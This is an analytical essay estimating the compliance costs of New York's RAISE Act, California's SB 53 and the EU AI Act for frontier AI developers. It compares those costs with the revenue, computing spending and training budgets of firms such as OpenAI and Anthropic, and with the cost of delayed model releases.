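Developers will probably organise their incident reporting everywhere around the shorter, 72-hour deadline, because running one process is simpler than running two. The difference in deadlines, New York's fee and the annual audits in Illinois justify some of the industry's demand for a single federal law, which Anthropic and Bores also said they would prefer.

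Counting AI bills exaggerates the burden of frontier safety laws. Richardson and Tanenblatt cite more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which at least 145 became law, but the examples they describe are rules for hiring tools. A frontier developer may have to follow some of those rules, for instance when it recruits staff, but they don't add to the cost of frontier safety laws.

The trade groups' concern about secrecy is reasonable, but nobody has put a dollar figure on it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their published frameworks, though they have to justify the redactions, and it keeps their summaries of internal risks confidential. New York must also let developers submit their summaries confidentially and must take reasonable precautions to limit access, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

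Confidential files can still leak, and a state office that holds risk summaries from every large developer is an attractive target for hackers. If a leak would cost a developer $500 million and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year. Both inputs are guesses, but the result is more than most estimates of what the paperwork costs in staff time. Developers can limit the damage by leaving technical details out of the summaries, and the state can make a leak less likely by spending more on security.

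## The costs set against revenues and training budgets

Four models a year would cost a developer about $6.1 million at The Future Society's estimate of €1.41 million per model. That would have been 1.6% of Anthropic's revenue in 2024, but only 0.009% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The percentage fell about 170-fold in two years purely because sales grew, so any claim that compliance costs "a tiny share of revenue" needs to specify the company and date.

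### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualised revenue is an informal measure, which usually extends a month's or quarter's sales to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes the measure as income from current subscriptions plus projected customer use of the products.

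SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, not annualised revenue. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, which summarises audited accounts that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. The $6.1 million is 0.047% of that figure and 0.012% of the $50 billion.

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, which left it with an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Landymore puts the operating loss for the latest quarter alone at $13.5 billion. The company expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, which is $6.1 million in a little over an hour. Because it has no profits, it has to pay for compliance with investors' money, and Forlini reports that it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It still has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so a bill of a few million dollars would not strain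 it.

Anthropic's finances are better documented because it filed to go public in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The operating loss was $693 million, and Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter.

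The reported breakdown of Anthropic's computing bill separates research from serving customers but doesn't list safety on its own. Dangerous-capability evaluations would probably count as research and filters on users' requests as serving customers, so the cost of each is included in a much larger total. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it is willing to pay for safety. A company has an obvious reason to do that when writing for investors.

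Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to revenue in the first half of the year, that is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, more than 100 times the $6.1 million. Very little of any revenue lost from these customers could count as a cost of SB 53 or the AI Act, because Anthropic wrote the policies itself and the percentage doesn't show how many of the customers posed a severe risk.

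### Three kinds of training budget

The narrowest measure of a training budget counts only the computing for a model's final training run. O'Keefe and Frazier put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $100 million in 2023. A run ten times as large would cost about $1 billion at the same price per operation, or less if computing has become cheaper since.

A developer can make its reported development cost look very small by leaving out related training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that this figure excludes the cost of training R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped to train V3. The Future Society's cheapest case, €824,000 for a much smaller model than the 10^26 one, would be about 15% of DeepSeek's reported cost. Including R1 would lower that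 percentage, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much because DeepSeek did not report R1's cost.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also recommended a narrow count that covers only end-to-end training and excludes versions the developer discards. *Practical Principles* objects that this gives developers a loophole where a law depends on the count. A narrow count would also make compliance look more expensive relative to training.

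A broader measure of the training budget counts all the computing a company uses for research, including experiments and models it never releases. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Research and development therefore took at least $4.5 billion, or about $9 billion a year at that rate, which would pay for some 90 training runs at $100 million each.

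The Future Society used the widest budget, which included the full purchase price of the chips. That budget no longer describes Anthropic well, because the company mostly rents its computing. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). However, Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in computing contracts that Tully counts, and it has begun to buy chips for some data centres.

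These measures produce very different percentages for one company and one compliance bill:

| Measure of Anthropic's size | Amount | $6.1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $386 million | 1.6% |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.13% |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.2 billion | 0.009% |
| All computing in the first half of 2026, times two | $17.9 billion | 0.03% |
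| Research computing in the same period, times two | at least $8.9 billion | at most 0.07% |
| Capital spending in the same period, times two | $964 million | 0.6% |

The yearly and third-quarter revenues come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Revenue is the right comparison for judging whether a company could absorb the cost or pass it on to customers. Research computing is better for judging whether the duties noticeably slow model development. Capital spending is a poor measure for a company that rents, since leasing chips instead of buying them would raise the percentage without changing the burden.

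Recorded revenue also depends on how a company accounts for commissions. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that sells $600 million of services this way and pays a fifth in commission could record either $600 million or $480 million in revenue, one above California's $500 million threshold and the other below it. The statute refers to gross revenue, which supports using the larger figure.

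### Low, middle and high estimates

The main comparison covers a company at SB 53's revenue threshold, a company the size of OpenAI and a training budget. It makes these assumptions:

- Each company releases four frontier models a year and shares no costs with others.
- The low estimate is for paperwork. It takes the chatbots' highest answer for New York's original bill, 2,810 hours in the first year, at $148 an hour.
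- The middle estimate is The Future Society's €1.41 million per model, converted at its rate of €0.92 to the dollar.
- The high estimate is $12.9 million a year for tests and monitoring staff, with filters priced separately.
- Serving customers takes 18% of revenue, the most that Anthropic's reported figures allow. Filters add either 1% to that, like Anthropic's recent system, or 24%, like its system of January 2025.
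- The training budget is $400 million, enough for four runs of 10^26 operations at the 2023 price.

In the high estimate, the developer runs seven agent benchmarks five times on each model at the highest observed price ($38,000). It hires five outside experts for three weeks in each of four risk areas ($900,000 per model) and pays in full for an investigation like METR's at OpenAI ($580,000 per model). It also pays for two biology trials with novices a year ($3.8 million) and staffs three monitoring desks around the clock ($3 million). The benchmark and trial prices come from real projects, while the expert and staff costs are estimated from wage rates.

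| Yearly cost | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue | Training budget of $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: paperwork, $0.4 million | 0.08% | 0.0008% | 0.1% |
| Middle: four models, $6.1 million | 1.2% | 0.012% | 1.5% |
| High: tests and monitoring staff, $12.9 million | 2.6% | 0.026% | 3.2% |
| High, plus filters that add 1% | 2.8% | 0.21% | not comparable |
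| High, plus filters that add 24% | 6.9% | 4.3% | not comparable |

Filters run after training, and their cost depends on how many customers use the model, so expressing that cost as a share of a training budget would mean little.

In the first three rows, the smaller company's share is 100 times the larger one's because both pay the same amount. With the older filters, it is only 1.6 times as large, and the company with $50 billion in revenue pays about $2.2 billion a year. Cutting the overhead from 24% to 1% would save that company about $2.1 billion a year, so it has a strong incentive to engineer a cheaper filter.

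The filter rows are the least certain. OpenAI probably spends a larger share of its revenue on serving users than Anthropic does. In 2025, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, were close to half of its $34 billion in costs and exceeded its revenue, though they may also include training. If serving users took 50% of revenue, filters would cost 0.5% of revenue at the lower overhead and 12% at the higher one.

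No row includes the cost of protecting model weights, because nobody appears to have published one. That cost would need to reach $500 million a year to add one percentage point for the larger company, but only $5 million a year for the smaller one, which is what a security team of 25 people would cost at $200,000 each.

The low estimate is closest to what California requires of a company that commits to little in its framework, while the middle and high estimates are closer to the work Article 55 requires. All the figures except The Future Society's are gross costs.

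### Companies just over the line

A company with $501 million in revenue must meet all of California's requirements with a hundredth of OpenAI's revenue. It probably also releases fewer than four frontier models a year. If it releases only one, the middle cost estimate falls to $1.5 million, or 0.3% of its revenue.

A sudden increase in duties at $500 million in sales could tempt a company to stay just below that threshold. If the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs about $31 million in extra sales to cover the $6.1 million cost of the heavier duties. Staying below the threshold would therefore make financial sense only for a company that otherwise expected sales between $500 million and $531 million. If the heavier duties cost no more than the $416,000 of paperwork, that range shrinks to about $2 million, and hardly any company would have a reason to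 limit its sales.

Frontier developers can also pass through this zone quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. If SB 53 had been in force then, Anthropic would have counted as a smaller developer for all of 2025, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. The full duties would have begun in January 2026, when $6.1 million was 0.13% of the previous year's sales. The one-year lag makes the law cheaper for fast-growing companies. It also means a leading developer could spend most of a year, and release several powerful models, with only the lighter duties.

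A company whose sales had stalled at $550 million would keep paying 1.1% of revenue every year in the middle case. New York's fee would make this slightly worse if the state divided it equally among developers. A share of $544,000, the higher figure derived from California's budget, is 0.1% of revenue at the threshold and 0.001% at $50 billion. The state could avoid this by dividing the fee in proportion to revenue, which its law leaves open.

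### EU providers with little or no revenue

Costs are highest as a percentage of revenue in Europe, because the AI Act has no revenue threshold and can apply even to a company that has not yet sold anything. The Future Society's estimate for a model just above 10^25 operations is €981,000, or about $1.1 million. For a start-up with one such model and $10 million in revenue, that would be 11% of revenue.

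This is usually less serious than it sounds. A company in this position is funded by investors and has already raised enough to train a very large model. If it has raised $300 million, the $1.1 million is under 0.4% of its funds. A developer that rented its chips for a final run costing €30 million would pay about 3% more. Investors who accept the risk of a failed training run will probably accept the added cost, although the wait for tests might worry them more.

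The burden is more serious for a university or nonprofit group that gets computing time from a sponsor and gives its model away. The donated computing time makes the group a provider of a model with systemic risk but doesn't cover the cost of testing, and the group has no customers to charge. The maximum fine is also a greater burden for small providers, because even for them it is €15 million, more than the start-up in this example earns in a year. The risk of such a large fine could lead a small provider to spend more on lawyers than its tests would cost.

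As chips get cheaper, the computing threshold covers more small organisations whose costs are a high percentage of their revenue or training budget. *Practical Principles* therefore recommends updating thresholds regularly. It also recommends separate triggers for cost and computing, so that a developer can't avoid coverage by keeping one of them low, but this would bring in more of these small organisations. SB 53 narrows coverage by combining its computing threshold with one for revenue.

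### What a week of delay costs

Delaying a new model's release could easily cost a developer more than everything in the ratio table. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $960 million a week, but a one-week delay would cost it less than that because customers would keep paying to use the old model.

At the other extreme, customers merely buy a week later. The company loses the use of $960 million for a week, which costs about $0.9 million at 5% annual interest. The two extremes differ by a factor of about 1,000.

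A more realistic estimate uses the revenue the new model would add. If the model raises sales by 10%, a week's delay costs $96 million in revenue, or about $79 million after subtracting the cost of serving customers, which is 18% of that revenue. The $79 million is still six times the high estimate for a year of tests and monitoring staff. If the delay affects only Europe, and Europe accounts for a fifth of sales, the lost revenue is about $19 million.

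Whether a delay permanently reduces a developer's income depends on when the next model is released. Schneier (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argues that frontier models lose their value within months, so a developer has very little time to earn back what it spent. Suppose a model sells for 26 weeks before its successor replaces it. If the successor's release date is fixed, a one-week delay permanently removes one week of sales, or about 4% of the model's earnings. If the successor is also delayed by a week, the model still sells for 26 weeks and the developer receives the income a week later.

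New models appear to matter a great deal to Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A six-month delay would not necessarily cost it that much revenue, because many of those customers were already paying for an older model and switched.

Revenue growth is a better guide to the cost of a late release. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3% a week. If new models caused all of that growth and a late release set it back by one week, later weekly sales would be about $36 million lower than otherwise, or about $470 million over a quarter. Much of the growth presumably had other causes, so this is a generous upper estimate for Anthropic.

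Competition could raise the cost of a delay. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue stalled partly because customers were disappointed with GPT-6.2, while Google's latest model was taking market share. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to a period when its models compared less well with others. Customers evidently switch when a rival has a better product, and some who leave during a delay may not return. But OpenAI's trouble came from a model it had already released, and a company that skips tests to launch a week earlier gains little if customers don't like the model.

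A delay does less harm to a developer when its competitors face the same delay. If every developer needs two extra weeks before a European launch, none gains a lead and customers have no better product to switch to. The law's effect on competition therefore depends on how much the delays differ between companies. A large developer with an experienced compliance team might need three days for a model report that takes a newcomer three weeks.

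Developers may also have to pay for computing capacity that sits idle while a model waits for approval. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or about $430 million a week, and must pay for most of its contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it. If 10% of that capacity went unused for a week, Anthropic would waste $43 million. The real figure should be much lower, because Anthropic would more likely use the chips for research or to serve the older model.

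### When the law causes the wait

Only part of the time between training and launch can be a compliance cost:

delay caused by the law = launch date with the law − launch date without it

Suppose a developer would spend four weeks on its own tests before a launch. If its staff can write the model report during those four weeks, the law adds no delay. If the last section has to wait for the final test results and takes another week, the law delays the launch by a week. But if the company's data centres won't be ready for new customers for six weeks anyway, that extra week doesn't delay the launch.

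The Code's fixed deadlines need not delay a launch. A company must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before launch, but can do so while the model is still training. The risk of delay comes from the full assessment before launch, especially if it finds a problem. The time spent fixing that problem is attributable to the law only if the developer would otherwise have launched without the fix, and in that case the law is working as legislators intended.

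Evidence on actual testing times is thin, and the sources disagree. The Future Society assumed internal and external evaluations for a 10^26 model that would take about 11 months if run one after the other. It considered its times for internal evaluations consistent with observed practice, and drew on GPT-4's system card and interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluators. If a model had only six months to sell before going out of date, 11 months of testing would make it out of date at launch.

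METR described a gap of days or a few weeks between the end of training and launch. That is compatible with The Future Society's account if most testing happens during training, or if developers now test for much less time than The Future Society expected. The second possibility fits New York's Alex Bores's complaint that competition pushes companies to cut their testing. Developers' release dates alone can't settle the matter, because an outsider would also need to know when the tests, the report and the data centres were each ready, and what the company would have done without the law.

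A company with $50 billion in revenue would lose $96 million in revenue for each week a law delayed a model, so the law's cost depends largely on which account is closer to the truth. A delay of 11 months, or 48 weeks, would cost the company about $4.6 billion per model, far more than any test, while a delay of three days would cost about $41 million.

Companies other than open-weight developers can also avoid waiting by launching with tighter restrictions and relaxing them later, as Anthropic did for biology questions with Fable 5. Where the law allows this, delay can't cost much more than temporarily losing some biologists' business.

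Some delays will happen only if a law requires them. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does too. A legal waiting period longer than developers already accept, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets, would therefore impose a real cost, and legislators would have to justify it by the harm it prevents.

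### Why a small percentage does not justify a duty

A duty that costs a company 0.012% of its revenue can still be a waste of money, because its value depends on the harm it prevents. OpenAI could afford to file the same report with 50 agencies, for example, but doing so would make nobody safer.

A developer's $6.1 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of an incident causing $1 billion in damage, SB 53's threshold for property, by 0.6 percentage points. That would be hard to achieve if the risk was already well below 1%. For a disaster costing $100 billion, a reduction of 0.006 points would be enough. The older filters, at $2.2 billion a year for a company of OpenAI's size, would have to prevent about two $1 billion incidents every year or reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by 0.2 points. They are the most expensive item in the ratio table, but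 they could be the best value there if models can really help someone start a pandemic.

Such calculations help to compare duties, but they can't prove that a duty is worth its cost, because nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities. For example, a legislator who doubted that quarterly summaries made any difference could reasonably drop them, however cheap they are, and keep an expensive evaluation that had a good chance of revealing a dangerous model.

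Staff time may also be a better measure of the cost than money. Under The Future Society's assumptions, four models at 10^26 would occupy two red-teamers for about 21 months each, or 3.6 working years in total. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, so this is under 0.1% of its staff. But few people can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and if they spend their time formatting results for three governments, the company loses safety work it can't easily replace by hiring.

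A low percentage for OpenAI also doesn't show that the duties are harmless to competition. A table of current revenues omits the companies most likely to suffer, which are those that give up, sell themselves to a larger rival or never start. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay, was about 10% in the first half of 2026. A company at the threshold with the same margin would lose about 12% of its profit to a cost of 1.2% of revenue, while the cost to a company with $50 billion in revenue would be only 0.012% of revenue.

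Schneier describes the leading models as basically commodities, with open-source and Chinese rivals only a few months behind and giving similar models away. If he is right, a small company can't raise its prices to recover the cost, because customers can get nearly the same product elsewhere.

For a newcomer at the very top of the market, though, tests and paperwork are a minor obstacle compared with raising money for computing. Matching Anthropic's research computing would take about $9 billion a year, and the $12.9 million for tests and monitoring staff would add 0.14% to that. The argument that these laws hurt competition is stronger for companies a step behind, which train one or two large models on rented chips and sell to a particular industry or country. For them the middle and high estimates are a significant expense, and a month's delay could take up much of the few months in which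 their model is worth buying.
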